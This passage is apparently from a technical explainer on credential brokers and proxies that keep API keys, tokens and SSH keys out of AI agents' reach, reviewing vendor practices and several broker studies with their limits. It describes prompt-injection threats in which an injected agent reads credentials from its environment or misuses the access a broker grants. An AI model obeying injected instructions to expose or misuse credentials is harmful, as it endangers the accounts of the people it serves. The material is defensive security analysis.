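Anthropic's *secure deployment* guide recommends this arrangement for installations that need extra protection, and OpenAI gives similar advice for agents that use other companies' services. Anthropic's own hosted agents originally ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic later adopted this arrangement for those agents.

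OpenAI's hosted version of Codex uses a simpler method for some secrets. OpenAI says it makes them available while a script sets up the machine, then removes them before the agent starts. This works for a key used to download private packages, but not for a password the agent needs to investigate a failed login.

### Tests of brokers

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that gives agents narrow permissions instead of secrets. For example, an agent might be allowed to send one type of request to one address. Each permission works only in the current session, expires after a set time, covers a limited number of uses, and can be revoked at any point.

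They compared the broker with two setups in which the agent had the secret directly. When a prompt asked for an API key, both setups revealed it every time, and the broker never did. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to answer.

Scripts drove these tests, so the 100% isn't the rate at which real agents leak keys. The design almost guarantees the 0%, because a program can't print a key it doesn't have. Jin and colleagues also tested whether the narrow permissions prevented unauthorised requests, but no such request succeeded in any setup, even without the broker, so the test can't show that the permissions made a difference.

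*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports that a broker made by Corvic, the company that employs the paper's authors, behaved as expected in all 16 checks. A request to GitHub succeeded, while the token was missing from the environment variables and from the files where programs usually keep credentials. Three websites that send back whatever they receive did not receive the token. This is good evidence that the broker worked in those cases, but 16 checks chosen by its makers are not enough to show how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

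A request to another service failed because Corvic's broker put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but an agent would have trouble repairing such a fault because the broken setting is in the broker, where the agent can't see or change it.

### What brokers leave exposed

A broker protects the secret but not necessarily the account behind it, because an agent under an attacker's influence can still ask the broker for anything it allows. Corvic's researchers used their judgement to rate several risks on a scale of up to 25, before and after adding a broker. The risk from pasted secrets fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the risk from credentials with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. A broker wouldn't have prevented the GitHub attack that Ganesan describes, because the agent used its token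 only for things the token allowed.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which an audit found keys scattered through shell settings, `.env` files, and configuration files that every user could read. Each agent now has its own proxy. An attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy, within its limits on destinations and the number of requests, but can't take the keys and use them elsewhere.

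Services can also send secrets back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers, including the token the proxy just added. Docker checks each response for what it calls custom secrets, but not for its ordinary stored secrets. It masks the original value and its JSON, URL and Base64 encodings, but warns that this won't catch every altered form, such as a secret split between two fields.

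SSH is the usual way to log in to remote servers. By default, Docker lets sandboxed programs ask the developer's machine to sign SSH logins. The programs can't copy the private key, but they can use it while the connection is open. Jin and colleagues chose a stricter design, in which the broker itself runs a limited set of commands on the remote server and returns the output.

Neither design would help much in the invented database case. Docker's proxy adds secrets only to web request headers, and Jin and colleagues' broker supports only web requests and SSH. PostgreSQL uses its own protocol for logins, so either the agent would still need the password or the team would need a broker made for databases. With such a broker, the wrong server address would probably be in the broker's settings, and a person would have to correct it.

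Brokers also collect many secrets in one place, and most of those secrets would still work for anyone who stole them. Ganesan proposes to avoid this with keys that never leave a secure chip. A service would give the agent a temporary token that works only with the key on the chip, so a token copied from a transcript would be useless on another machine. Nobody has built the full system yet, and services would have to support it. For those that don't, the design falls back on a broker.
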